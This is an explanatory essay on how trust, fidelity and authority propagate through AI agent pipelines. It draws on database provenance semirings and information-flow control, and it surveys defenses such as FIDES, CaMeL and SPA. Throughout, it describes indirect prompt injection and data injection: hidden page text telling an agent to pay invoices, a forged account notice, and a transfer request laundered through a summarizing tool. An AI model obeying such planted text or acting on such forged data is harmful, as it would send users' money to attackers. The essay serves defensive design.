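# How trust should pass through chains of tools, retrievers and summarizers in AI systems

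## How a claim travels through tools, retrievers and summarizers

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that generates text, also chooses actions, such as searching the web, opening files, sending messages and, if its owner connects it to a bank account, paying bills. Much of the information an agent acts on is second-hand. A statement starts out on a web page or in an email, and other software then fetches, shortens, rewords and stores it, sometimes weeks before the agent uses it. Work on computer security, databases, cryptography and the grading of intelligence reports offers competing answers about how much to trust the statement by then.

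### The steps on the way

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The program keeps a running text, called the context, which starts with the developer's instructions and a list of tools. A tool is any program that the model can call, such as a browser or a payment system. The program adds the user's request and sends the whole context to the language model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. If the model returns a tool call, the tool runs, and the program adds its response to the context and sends the whole context to the model again.

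A retriever is a tool that searches a collection of documents, or the web, and returns the passages that best match a query. It adds no words, but its ranking determines which passages reach the model. A summarizer is usually another language model that shortens text, and because it rewrites the text, it can change the meaning. Memory is a store outside the model where an agent keeps notes from one session to the next. Writing a note can involve as much rewording as summarizing. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes Mem0, a memory system in which one model call extracts candidate facts from each pair of messages. A second call is used to compare each candidate with similar stored notes and decide whether to add, update or delete.

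What looks like a single tool can contain several of these steps. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) analyzes the page-fetching tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent supplies an address and a question. The tool checks the address against a list of forbidden domains, downloads the page, converts it to a plainer format, trims it if it is long, and passes it with the question to a small, fast model. The agent receives only that model's short answer. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a similar default that keeps the full page out of the main agent's context. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can also delegate a task to a subagent, and the parent conversation then receives the subagent's final result without the tool calls and outputs behind it. An agent that delegates a web search may therefore be working from a summary of a summary.

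Each retrieval, tool call, summary, memory write or message between agents is a hop. A derivation chain is the sequence of hops from the first source to the point of use. Chains branch and join when an output has several inputs, and the record of them is a derivation graph. This graph is one form of provenance, the account of where information came from and what happened to it on the way.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, models a whole agent run as a graph. Some nodes are artifacts with content, such as a document, a tool output or a memory note, and the rest are events, such as a retrieval or a tool call. Labels on the edges distinguish derivation (one text was made by transforming another) from support (one text gives good reason to believe another). A complete chain from a note back to a web page establishes only derivation, so the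 page may still be worthless as evidence.

### A supplier's new bank account

Suppose a company runs an agent that pays its suppliers. A notice on a web page gives a new bank account number for one supplier. The notice reaches the agent by the following route.

| Step | What happens | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The notice gives the new account number | source reliability 0.60 |
| Scraper | Downloads the page and strips out everything except the text | hop fidelity 0.95 |
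| Extraction tool | Picks out the supplier's name and the account number | hop fidelity 0.98 |
| Summarizer | Turns these into one sentence | hop fidelity 0.90 |
| Memory | Stores the sentence word for word as a note | none |
| Agent | Finds the note when an invoice falls due, and can pay | none |

These figures are all fictitious. A source reliability of 0.60 means that sixty out of a hundred similar notices on similar pages would be right. A hop fidelity of 0.95 means that the scraper preserves the text's meaning 95 times in a hundred; in the other five it might drop a line or fetch an outdated copy. The memory step has no figure because the example assumes an exact copy. That assumption is probably too optimistic, since Mem0 uses two rounds of model calls.

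Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, provide measurements for summarizers to compare with the invented 0.90. They passed short claims through five summarizing steps in a row, using claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER that the evidence there neither supports nor contradicts. After each step, an automatic classifier compared the output with the original claim. When the same model did all five steps, 74.7% of outputs were equivalent to the original after the first step and 62.7% after the fifth, averaged over five small open-weight models. When the five models took turns, the share fell from 93.5% to 31.3%, and about one in five of the final outputs contradicted the original. Every step used a prompt for a "concise verified summary" but supplied no evidence to verify the claim against.

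So 0.90 is within the range for a first summary by a small model, and a company would probably give the job to a stronger one. But the losses were uneven, which is a problem for anyone who wants one number per hop. In the single-model runs, the share fell by about 25 percentage points at the first step and about 12 over the next four combined. In the mixed sequence, it fell from 79.3% to 41.6% at the fourth step alone. Cao and Dou tried only one order of models, so we can't tell from their data whether the fourth model was poor at the task or the text had become hard to summarize by then.

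### Three things called trust

People who ask whether the agent should trust the note may mean any of three things. The first is how likely the claim is to be true, meaning that the supplier holds this account. The second is fidelity, or how often each hop passes on what it received without changing the meaning. The third is authority, or whether a piece of information may justify an action at all, however likely it is to be true.

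A tool can reproduce a false claim with perfect fidelity. A scraper that copies a forged notice letter for letter, for example, also copies the forger's account number. A garbled summary can in principle be true by luck, though this is very unlikely for an account number.

Authority is the least familiar of the three, and AI companies have written rules for it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by system messages, developers, users and default guidelines. Tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text have "no authority by default", and the model must treat any instructions in them as information. It may report that a web page contains a request for payment, but that request is not a reason to pay. The ranking doesn't measure accuracy. A weather service is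 usually right even though it has no authority over an agent, and a user who has authority can still mistype an account number. The word "trust" can blur this distinction, as when OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) calls instructions from higher-ranked sources "more trusted" to mean that they take priority.

A variation on the supplier case separates all three meanings. Suppose the supplier has changed banks, and a stranger who knows this emails the correct account number to the company. The claim is true and the mail server delivers it with perfect fidelity, but the agent should not pay based on that email, because the company never gave strangers the power to redirect its money.

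One might reply that authority is only a form of caution, and that the company would pay no matter who had sent the number if it were sure enough that the number was right. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) propose a formula roughly in this spirit in *SoK*, a survey of agent security. They multiply trust in the agent's beliefs by trust in its intentions and divide the result by the risk of the action. The agent acts alone if the score is above an upper threshold, the user has to confirm if it is between the upper and lower thresholds, and the system refuses if it is below the lower one. The formula has no separate term for who was entitled to ask.

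The weakness of this approach is that outsiders control much of the evidence. An agent that pays whenever a message looks reliable enough will pay fraudsters, who are good at making messages look reliable. If only the supplier's registered contact can change the bank details, and only after a phone call, a persuasive message from anyone else can't change them. But Shi and colleagues are right that relying on permissions alone is also a mistake. Their main complaint is that systems grant permissions once and leave them in force, so an agent with the power to pay keeps it even after taking in a page full of falsehoods. A payment should go through only if the evidence for it looks reliable and the instructions behind it come from someone authorized to give them.

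A user may also delegate authority to a document, for instance by telling an agent to follow the instructions on the company's internal wiki. The *Model Spec* describes a case in which an intruder has altered the wiki page so that its instructions also include switching off two-factor login. OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask the user, since a person who delegates authority to a page has not necessarily agreed to everything that might later appear on it.

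*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) examines notes that remain accurate as records but no longer justify acting on them. If the company confirms the supplier's account by phone in March and the supplier closes it in June, the note about the call is still true, but relying on it to make a payment is a mistake. The paper's remedy is to store each verdict with the reasons for it and consult them before acting. In the main test, this was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and needed 37% fewer verification calls, though only to the extent that the note's writer had recorded the reasons.

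### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection is an attack in which a language model follows instructions that someone has planted in untrusted content instead of doing what the user wanted. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves the instruction in a web page, an email or a document and waits for an agent to retrieve it during ordinary work. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the attacker never interacts with the model. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on applications built around language models. It works because the user's request and the retrieved text share a context, with no enforced boundary between them.

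A supplier's web page could contain white text on a white background telling any AI system that reads it to settle all open invoices today. A chatbot that obeyed would give a strange answer, but an agent with access to the bank would move money. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines the attack as planted text gaining influence over an agent although its source has no legitimate authority to direct it. Passing the text through more steps does not make it harmless. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a defense that checks tool calls against their provenance, counts the longest run of consecutive untrusted retrievals behind each value in a call. It treats a run of two or more as the signature of an injection that has passed through several steps to disguise its origin.

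An attack doesn't need to contain instructions. Choi and colleagues show that false data can misdirect an agent that mistakes it for trusted data, even as the agent carries out the user's task. The notice about the bank account could work in much the same way. It contains no command, but an agent that believed it would send the money to the wrong place while following a legitimate instruction to pay the invoice. A filter that checks only for hidden commands would miss it.

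### Four rules and two questions

Four rules compete to turn the record of a chain into a degree of trust.

- The minimum rule gives an output the trust of its least trusted input.
- The product rule multiplies the reliability of the source by the fidelity of every hop.
- The weighted rule counts each input according to its estimated influence on the output.
- The learned rule fits the reliabilities, or the way of combining them, to past outcomes.

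For the supplier's note, the minimum rule gives 0.60 and the product rule gives about 0.50. The minimum rule also requires less information, since it only needs trust levels to be ranked. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies it to agents by taking the lowest trust level among all the data that fed into a tool call, however far back. The product rule needs actual probabilities, which nobody has for authority.

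Every rule must specify two things about the places where chains join. One is how to combine inputs that are all needed. To pay the supplier, the agent needs the account number from the memory note and the amount from the invoice. An error in either makes the payment wrong, so the payment can be no more reliable than the less reliable input.

The other question is how to combine sources when either would be enough alone. Suppose the supplier has also mailed a letter with the same account number as the web page. Two sources that agree should count for more than one, provided neither was copied from the other. If the clerk who typed the letter took the number from the web page, the letter adds no evidence.

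A bare derivation graph shows both situations the same way, as two arrows running into one node. The graph in *Agent-Sentry* partly separates them because it labels each arrow with the argument it supplied, and the account number and the amount are different arguments. But it would show both the page and the letter as sources of the account number, without showing whether either would have been enough alone. Checking whether they are independent requires tracing the graph further back, where both may lead to the same origin. If a summary leaves out its sources, that part of the graph is missing.

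## What database provenance records and how it combines trust

A relational database stores facts as rows in tables, and a query builds new rows from the stored ones. Each query operation has a fixed definition, so the software can record which stored rows a result depends on and whether it needs all of them or only some. A bare derivation graph doesn't show whether the result needs all the rows or only some.

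### Why, where and how

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains the main kinds of provenance record with an invented travel portal. One table lists travel agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. BayTours appears in the answer because of three rows: its own entry among the agencies, a boat tour to Santa Cruz and a boat tour to Monterey.

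The simplest record, lineage, is the set of those three rows. It doesn't show that either tour would have been enough. Why-provenance, which Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) introduced in *Why and Where*, lists the sufficient combinations: the agency's entry with the Santa Cruz tour, or the agency's entry with the Monterey tour. If the Monterey tour turns out to be a mistake, why-provenance shows that BayTours still belongs in the answer.

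Where-provenance identifies the cell that a value was copied from. The phone number, for example, traces back to the phone column of BayTours' entry and not to any tour. A company about to pay a supplier would want to trace the account number this way. But where-provenance covers only exact copies, and it depends on how the query is written. The agency's name is in both tables, so two queries that always return the same rows can copy it from different tables.

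How-provenance also records how inputs combine and how often the query uses each. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) writes it as a polynomial in which each stored row has a letter. Multiplication joins rows used together to produce a result, and addition separates alternative ways to produce it. If *g* is the agency's entry and *s* and *m* are the two tours, the provenance of the BayTours result is *g*·*s* + *g*·*m*.

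In Green and colleagues' example, two results have the same lineage, rows *r* and *s*, but different polynomials, 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*. Every term of the first contains *r*, while the second has a term with only *s*. Someone who distrusts *r* should therefore drop the first result and keep the second, but can't tell this from the lineage alone.

### One expression, several rules

The plus and times signs in these polynomials need not mean ordinary arithmetic. They can stand for any pair of operations that forms a commutative semiring, which is a set of values with

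- a "times" that combines inputs used together, and a "plus" that combines alternative derivations, where order and grouping make no difference to either;
- a value 0 for an absent input, which changes nothing when added and gives 0 when multiplied;
- a value 1 for an input that is always available, which changes nothing when multiplied;
- the distributive law, *p*·(*a* + *b*) = *p*·*a* + *p*·*b*.

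The structure doesn't need subtraction or division. Green and colleagues proved that a standard list of rules for rearranging queries holds for annotated rows exactly when the annotations form such a structure. Databases routinely rearrange queries to make them faster, and this shouldn't change a row's trust score.

They also proved that the polynomial is the most general record of this kind. Software can compute it once, and later substitute the values and operations of any other commutative semiring. The result is the same as if it had used those values from the start. Grädel and Tannen (2018), in *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, list several semirings that fit, including these:

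| Semiring | Inputs used together | Alternative derivations | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy (max-min) | lowest value | highest value | trust levels |
| Viterbi (max-product) | product | highest value | confidence scores |
| Access control | strictest clearance | loosest clearance | who may read a result |
| Counting | product | sum | number of derivations |

Max-min extends the minimum rule to results that can be derived in more than one way. Each derivation gets the trust of its least trusted input, and the result gets the trust of its most trusted derivation. *Causality Laundering* uses only the minimum, so adding a weak source to a well-supported claim lowers the claim's trust.

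### Two summaries of one page

In the original framework, only the stored rows carry annotations, because database operations do not garble rows. Summarizers do garble text, so their hops need annotations too. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza, 2023) mentions a simple way to annotate a rule as well as the facts it uses, by adding an extra fact that stands for the rule and making it an input. A hop can be annotated the same way, by making "Summarizer A kept the meaning" an input with its own letter and value.

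Suppose two summarizers each condense the supplier's web page, and both summaries give the new account number. The page has a source reliability of 0.6 (*p*), and each summarizer has a hop fidelity of 0.9 (*a* and *b*). Either summary would be enough for the agent, so the provenance is *p*·*a* + *p*·*b*.

Max-min gives each chain the lower of 0.6 and 0.9, then takes the higher chain score, which is 0.60. Max-product gives each chain 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the higher score is also 0.54. Someone who treats the chains as independent evidence would calculate the chance that at least one holds, 1 − (1 − 0.54)², or about 0.79.

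If the two summarizers make their errors independently, the exact probability that the page is right and at least one summary is faithful is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.594. The figure of 0.79 must be too high, because the page is right only 60% of the time and summarizing it again doesn't change that. With ten summaries of the same page, the independence formula would give 0.9996. Intelligence analysts call this mistake circular reporting, and it also arises in webs of trust when two paths between key holders pass through the same person.

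The independence formula is correct, however, if each summary comes from a different page and the pages have nothing to do with each other.

| Method | Both summaries from one page | Summaries from two independent pages |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Max-product | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Independence formula | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Exact probability | 0.594 | 0.79 |

The two semirings take the maximum, so repeating the same page doesn't raise the trust score, but real corroboration doesn't raise it above that of the most trusted source either. A cautious company might accept that, because sometimes phoning a supplier unnecessarily costs less than paying a fraudster because ten copies of one notice agreed.

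Taking the maximum also handles loops. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues, 2022) discusses Datalog, a query language in which a fact can help derive itself and so have infinitely many derivations. Counting them gives infinity. Under max-min or max-product, going round the loop again only adds inputs, so the longer derivation can't score higher than the shorter one and the fact's score doesn't change. An agent that writes new notes from its old ones could use a rule with this property.

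### Why one number per claim is not enough for probability

In the table above, each of the first three methods gives the same answer in both columns. Max-product and the independence formula have the same inputs in both cases, two chains with a value of 0.54 each. The correct answers are 0.594 and 0.79, so no formula that uses only the two chain values can get both right.

Prob

abilities break the distributive law. To calculate them correctly, "times" must be the ordinary product for independent inputs that a result needs together, and "plus" must be *a* + *b* − *ab* for independent alternatives. If we combine the summarizers first, *p*·(*a* + *b*) is 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594. If we multiply out first, *p*·*a* + *p*·*b* is 0.54 + 0.54 − 0.54², or about 0.79. The distributive law requires these results to be equal, so these operations on the numbers from 0 to 1 do not form a semiring, and the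 answer depends on the order of calculation.

Using an input twice causes a similar problem. If the page has a 0.6 probability of being right, using it twice doesn't change that probability, but multiplication gives 0.36. Max-product has this flaw even though it is a proper semiring. Cheney and colleagues give two equivalent queries that return the same result, with provenance *t* for the first and *t*² + *t*·*u* for the second, where *u* is a second row. If *t* is 0.6 and *u* is 0.9, max-product gives 0.60 for the first query and 0.54 for the second, though the evidence is the same. Max-min gives 0.60 for both.

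Green and colleagues represent probability with sets instead of numbers. Each row's annotation is the set of possible situations in which the row is present. "Times" becomes the overlap of two sets and "plus" their union, and these operations obey the semiring laws. The probabilities of the situations in the final set are added up only at the end, so a situation that two chains share is counted once. *Semirings of Evidence* (Baur and Studer, 2023) makes the same division in a logic of justified belief, using the Viterbi semiring for levels of trust and a semiring of sets for probabilistic evidence.

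### The cost of keeping the whole lineage

In a probabilistic database, each row has a probability of being present. *Efficient query evaluation on probabilistic databases* (Dalvi and Suciu, 2007) gives an example in which rows with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 each join with a shared row of probability 0.6. Treating the two joined rows as independent gives the answer a probability of 0.636, but the correct value is 0.54.

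One way to get the correct value is to keep the full expression, "(first row and shared row) or (second row and shared row)", list every combination of rows that makes it true, and add their probabilities. The three combinations have probabilities 0.24, 0.06 and 0.24, which add up to 0.54. But the number of combinations to check doubles with every extra row, so forty rows would mean checking more than a trillion.

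Dalvi and Suciu look for a more efficient order of calculation. In their example, a database can combine the 0.8 and the 0.5 first, which gives 0.9, and then use the shared 0.6 only once. Their algorithm finds such an order automatically whenever one exists. Some queries have no such order, and calculating their probabilities exactly is #P-complete, which puts it among counting problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient general solution. Of the ten queries Dalvi and Suciu considered from a standard benchmark, only two lacked such an order, and only when every condition in them was uncertain.

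For the hard queries, Dalvi and Suciu suggest random sampling or an order of operations that avoids large errors. Gatterbauer and Suciu run several fast calculations, each of which gives an upper bound on the true probability, and keep the lowest. An upper bound is a poor fit for an agent with access to a bank account, because it can overstate the strength of the evidence but never understate it.

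Trio, an early database system for uncertain data, stored the full expression alongside each result so that later queries over saved results could still detect a shared input. Cheney and colleagues show how it worked with another version of the travel portal. The entry for BayTours has a confidence of 0.7, and its bus and boat tours to Santa Cruz have 0.6 and 0.5. The result "BayTours goes to Santa Cruz" needs the agency's entry and at least one of the tours (0.8), so its confidence is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. An agent's memory would also need to store the expression. If it stores only "account number, confidence 0.54" twice, the agent can't tell that both came from one page.

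Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025), in *ProvSQL*, measured how provenance tracking performs on current software. ProvSQL is an extension to the widely used database PostgreSQL. It gives each row an identifier and stores the operations that connect rows as a graph, which users can later evaluate under whichever semiring they need. It handles where-provenance separately, because semirings do not capture it. Tracking provenance made queries take about two to three times as long on databases of up to 10 gigabytes. On a one-gigabyte database, ProvSQL recorded provenance for all 29 test queries but ran out of memory on three of them when calculating probabilities.

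A chain behind one payment is far smaller. It might involve ten or twenty uncertain inputs, and a computer can check a million combinations quickly. If someone had the correct expression for an agent's claim, computing time would seldom be the obstacle to evaluating it.

### Totals, the nearest thing to a summary

An aggregate is a single value that a database computes from many rows, such as a total, a count or a maximum. It is the closest database equivalent of a summary, and the polynomials described so far can't handle it. In *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) use the example of a department whose three employees earn 20, 10 and 15, for a total of 45. If the third row turns out to be false, the total changes to 30 rather than disappearing, as the result of an ordinary query might. A record that attached a polynomial to each possible total would need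 a separate entry for nearly every subset of employees, and the number of subsets doubles with each added employee.

The solution is to annotate the values inside the result as well as the rows. The total becomes *p*₁⊗20 + *p*₂⊗10 + *p*₃⊗15, where each salary keeps the letter of the row it came from. Setting *p*₃ to 0 and the other letters to 1 gives 30. If the letters instead stand for the number of copies of each row, two, three and one copies give 85. These expressions grow only polynomially with the size of the data. The method covers any aggregate in which order and grouping don't matter, including sums, products, minimums and maximums.

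Queries that use a total are more difficult. Whether one department's total exceeds another's can't be decided until the letters have values, so Amsterdamer and colleagues keep the whole comparison as a new symbol. Sen and colleagues write that nested aggregates still lack a clear meaning for arbitrary semirings. Their theorem connecting provenance to probability excludes aggregates, because uncertain rows produce a range of possible totals. An agent that summarizes summaries is doing something similar to nesting aggregates, with much less precise operations.

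Trio used a cruder method, which treated a total as depending on every row in its group together. With a hundred rows that are each 90% likely to be right, the probability that all are right is about 0.00003. This is a fair estimate of the chance that every input is correct, but a poor guide to whether the total is roughly correct. The method would work even less well for a written summary of a hundred pages, because a sentence may draw on only two of them, yet possible errors in the other ninety-eight would still lower its estimated probability of being correct.

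### When the operator is a language model

All of this depends on operators with known definitions. A database join uses both its inputs and a union accepts either, so the software can derive the polynomial from the query. A language model that reads two documents and writes a sentence provides no such polynomial. The sentence may depend on both documents, on only one, or on neither if it comes from the model's training. Any citation the model adds is also generated text and may be wrong. Researchers can estimate how much an output depended on each input, but that estimate doesn't show whether two inputs were both necessary or either would have been enough.

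Suppose the model reads the supplier's web page, with a reliability of 0.6, and an independent letter, with a reliability of 0.8, and reports both accurately. If its sentence combines a fact from each, the probability that the sentence is right is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If both documents state the same fact and either would support it, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.92.

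Some recent systems keep the algebra and apply it around the model. *TOKI* (2026) applies semiring provenance to agents' long-term memory. It contrasts this with LOTUS and similar data systems, which use a language model as another table operator to select or transform data the user already trusts. In *TOKI*, the model chooses between contradictory notes, and its choice determines what stays in memory. *PAGR* (2026) applies related ideas to retrieval. It accepts an inferred fact only if the fact comes with a witness, which is evidence that a program can check against a stated policy. It also describes work by Koomullil on certificates for the deterministic computation surrounding a model.

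Such checks can establish that a passage came from a particular document or that a rule applied to certain facts. They can't recover a polynomial for free text, because the step from the documents to the sentence has no definition to check against. A safe option is to assume that the sentence depends on everything in the model's context. This covers every document the model read, but one untrusted page in the context then lowers the trust of every sentence the model writes.

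## The minimum rule: as trusted as the least trusted input

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security in which software labels data and carries those labels from inputs to outputs. It normally treats everything in a model's context as an input, and it usually labels outputs by the minimum rule.

### Labels and joins

In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model of information flow. It places each file or program variable in a security class, lists the classes between which information may flow, and has an operation that works out the class of a result from the classes of its inputs. The classes form a lattice. They have an order, in which some pairs may be incomparable, and any two of them have a least upper bound, called their join. (A full lattice also has greatest lower bounds, but labeling outputs doesn't require them.)

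The same mathematics applies to secrecy and to integrity, meaning how far data deserves to be trusted. If the labels stand for secrecy, a report that draws on a secret file is itself secret. Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation wrote a report on integrity in 1977, and one of its policies, the low-water mark, is the minimum rule. Lecture slides from Purdue University give it as min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*)), where *i*(*s*) is the integrity level of a running program and *i*(*o*) that of a file. A program that reads a less trusted file drops to the file's level, and a file drops to the level of any less trusted program that changes it.

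The slides also compare what Biba's policies assume about programs. His ring policy lets programs read anything because it assumes they process their inputs correctly. A language model that follows instructions it finds on a web page breaks that assumption. The low-water mark policy assumes only that a program adds no low-integrity information. Language models don't quite meet this assumption either, since they sometimes make things up. Under the low-water mark, a summary of two trusted documents is labeled trusted even if the summarizer invented one of its figures.

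For agents, the simplest integrity lattice has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with the order T ⊑ U. Trusted data may go anywhere that accepts untrusted data, but not the reverse. The join, written ⊔, works as follows:

- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

Labels are ordered from less restricted to more restricted, so a higher label means less trust. This is why taking the least *upper* bound gives the *minimum* trust.

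A label can also be the set of people who could have influenced a text. If Ann or Bob could have written one document and Bob or Carla another, then any of the three could have influenced a text based on both, so the join of the two labels is their union. This works even when neither document is less trusted than the other.

### From a web page to a blocked payment

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that applies such labels to agents. They start from a simpler agent, which works like this:

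1. The developer's instructions and the user's request start out as trusted.
2. Each tool labels the data it returns, either as a whole or field by field. The body of an email from outside is untrusted.
3. The program keeps one label for the whole conversation and joins the label of each new message to it.
4. Whatever the model writes next gets the conversation's label.
5. Before a consequential tool call, such as a payment, the program checks that the call and its arguments are trusted. If they aren't, it blocks the call.

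Ordinary software performs the check, so a persuasive email can't change the outcome by fooling the model.

In the supplier example, the web page is untrusted, and so are the scraped text, the extracted account number, the summary and the note in memory. When the agent finds the note and tries to pay, the program blocks the payment. The user's instruction is trusted and the invoice may be too, but combining them with the note still gives U. With the invented figures instead of labels, the score is 0.60, the same as the web page's.

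The Agentic Reference Monitor, the system described in *Causality Laundering*, uses five levels of trust instead of two. From lowest to highest, they are tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, user input and system instructions. Tool descriptions come last because a malicious server can rewrite them to mislead the agent. For any step *v* in the derivation graph, the system computes

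MinTrust(*v*) = the minimum of τ(*u*) over all data items *u* from which *v* descends,

where τ(*u*) is the trust level of *u*. By default, it blocks a call if this is below "trusted tool output". Adding a hop can never raise the result, because the new step inherits all the old ancestors.

One of its tests resembles the supplier case. An agent reads an untrusted email asking for a $50,000 transfer, a formatting tool rewords it as a summary, and the agent tries to send the summary to the finance department. A simpler check, which tested only whether the text had appeared in an earlier tool result, let the message through because the formatting tool had produced it. The graph search traced the text back one step further, to the email, and blocked the message. The evaluation covers only three hand-built attacks, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would block legitimate calls.

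*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends the rule to memory. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, which contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay the invoice from yesterday. SPA stores each result with its label and restores the label on retrieval, so the number is still untrusted on Tuesday. A summary of a low-integrity email is also low-integrity. If an untrusted value determines which branch of a plan runs, SPA also labels every step in that branch as untrusted, even steps that use none of the untrusted text.

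### Why the rule suits authority

Adding more trusted inputs doesn't make up for one that an attacker controls. Suppose an agent reads nine internal documents with trust scores of 0.95 and a forged web page with a score of 0.10, then takes the account number for a payment from the forged page. The average score is about 0.87, which looks reassuring, but the money would go to the forger. The minimum score is 0.10, and it stays there if the agent reads more internal documents, even though the average moves closer to 0.95.

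Attackers also can't raise the minimum by adding their own material. Ten more forged pages or another round of summarizing will either leave it unchanged or lower it.

An attacker may lower the minimum on purpose. If one untrusted message in the context is enough to block payments, anyone who can get the agent to read an email can stop it from paying. Blocking a bank transfer is usually better than sending a fraudulent one, but it can still do harm, such as making a company miss a payroll deadline. The rule also depends on correct source labels. If an intruder has altered an internal wiki page labeled as trusted, the rule will pass the intruder's text along as trusted.

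### A poor estimate of truth

*Causality Laundering* calls its minimum a "worst-case lower bound", which is a fair description for trust labels. But if the numbers are probabilities, the minimum is the best case for a chain of hops, because a chain can't succeed more often than its least reliable hop.

If a chain has ten hops and each preserves the meaning 90% of the time, the minimum rule gives the whole chain a score of 0.9. The chain succeeds that often only if all ten hops fail on the same inputs, perhaps because they all mishandle the same kind of table. If the hops fail independently, the chain succeeds 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%. If no two hops ever fail on the same input, one of them fails every time and the chain never succeeds. The rule gives 0.9 in all three cases, and also for a single hop.

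The minimum rule's score also doesn't reflect changes anywhere except at the weakest point. In the supplier chain, replacing the summarizer with a perfect one leaves the score at 0.60, and so does lowering the scraper's score from 0.95 to 0.65. Hadith critics, who assess reports about the prophet Muhammad, also grade a chain of narrators by its weakest member, but their grades needn't be probabilities.

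When several sources support the same claim, the minimum instead understates how much to trust it. If a third independent source with a reliability of only 0.3 is added to the web page (0.6) and the independent letter (0.8), the chance that at least one is right rises from 0.92 to 0.94, but the minimum falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

### Label creep

Under the minimum rule, trust can fall but never recover. An agent that reads one outside email on Monday may treat everything it writes that week as untrusted, including notes that other agents will read. This spread of restrictive labels is called label creep.

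Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how a restrictive label spreads when several agents share a task. Most of their experiments used 1,000 randomly generated tasks of 20 tool calls each, in which some calls needed the output of others. To test the effect of network layout, they divided the calls among five agents and marked between 4 and 20 of the calls as sources of the label. An agent that made a marked call or passed on a labeled message kept the label for the rest of the task, with no way to remove it. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it. They call the label "high-sensitivity", but an "untrusted" label would spread in the same way.

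The network's layout affected the result because messages often have to pass through other agents. In a star, everything goes through a central orchestrator, which soon picks up the label and can pass it on. In a mesh, every agent has a direct link to every other. With four marked calls, the star lost about 5 percentage points more utility than the ideal layout for each task, a hierarchy about 4 and a ring about 3. The mesh did as well as the ideal. Denser networks, those with a larger share of the possible direct links, almost always lost less utility. The rank correlation between density and utility loss was as strong as −0.96, although it was based on only nine layouts.

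Using more agents also helped, since each one keeps its own context. But a mesh of 5 agents has 10 links and a mesh of 20 has 190, and a security team has to monitor all of them. Giving the marked tools to a few specialized agents, such as one that handles all the banking, took less effort and reduced the loss in every layout.

None of these measures can eliminate the loss. Marked calls count as lost by definition, even if the label spreads no further, so with ten marked calls out of twenty, the loss is at least 50%. Even in the ideal layout, a call that needs labeled data inherits the label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

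The simulation did not include a language model, so it measures how far labels spread, not how many tasks fail. Many tasks can still succeed under an untrusted label if the remaining steps are harmless, such as answering a question. A capable planner might also avoid restrictions by reordering its work, for example by making the payment before reading the outside email, but the simulation had no such planner.

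### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

One way to limit label creep is to propagate only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. Another is to keep untrusted text out of the planning model's context. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed doing this with two language models. One plans and calls tools without seeing untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads that text but can't call tools.

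CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, follows this pattern. The planning model turns the user's request into a program before any tools run. As the program runs, the quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text but can't change the program. Girrens and Wang explain that each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy for checking that record.

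FIDES is more flexible. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to other tools without reading it, so the conversation stays trusted. If the planner needs the contents, it can open the variable, but the conversation is untrusted from then on. It can also have the quarantined model answer a restricted question, such as whether any of three emails contains a meeting request. An attacker who controls the emails can influence a yes-or-no answer but can't use it to pass instructions to the planner. A policy may therefore allow the planner to act on that answer.

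Isolation protects the planner's decisions but not the values it passes along. An agent could plan to look up the supplier's account number in memory and pay the invoice without seeing the number. If the policy checks only the decision to pay, the money goes to whatever account is in the note. Costa and colleagues write that the policies in their tests did not check tool arguments. SPA rejects a plan if any argument is less trusted than the tool requires, which seems right to me for an account number.

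 It also means that the supplier's payment stays blocked until someone confirms the number.

### What isolation costs in completed tasks

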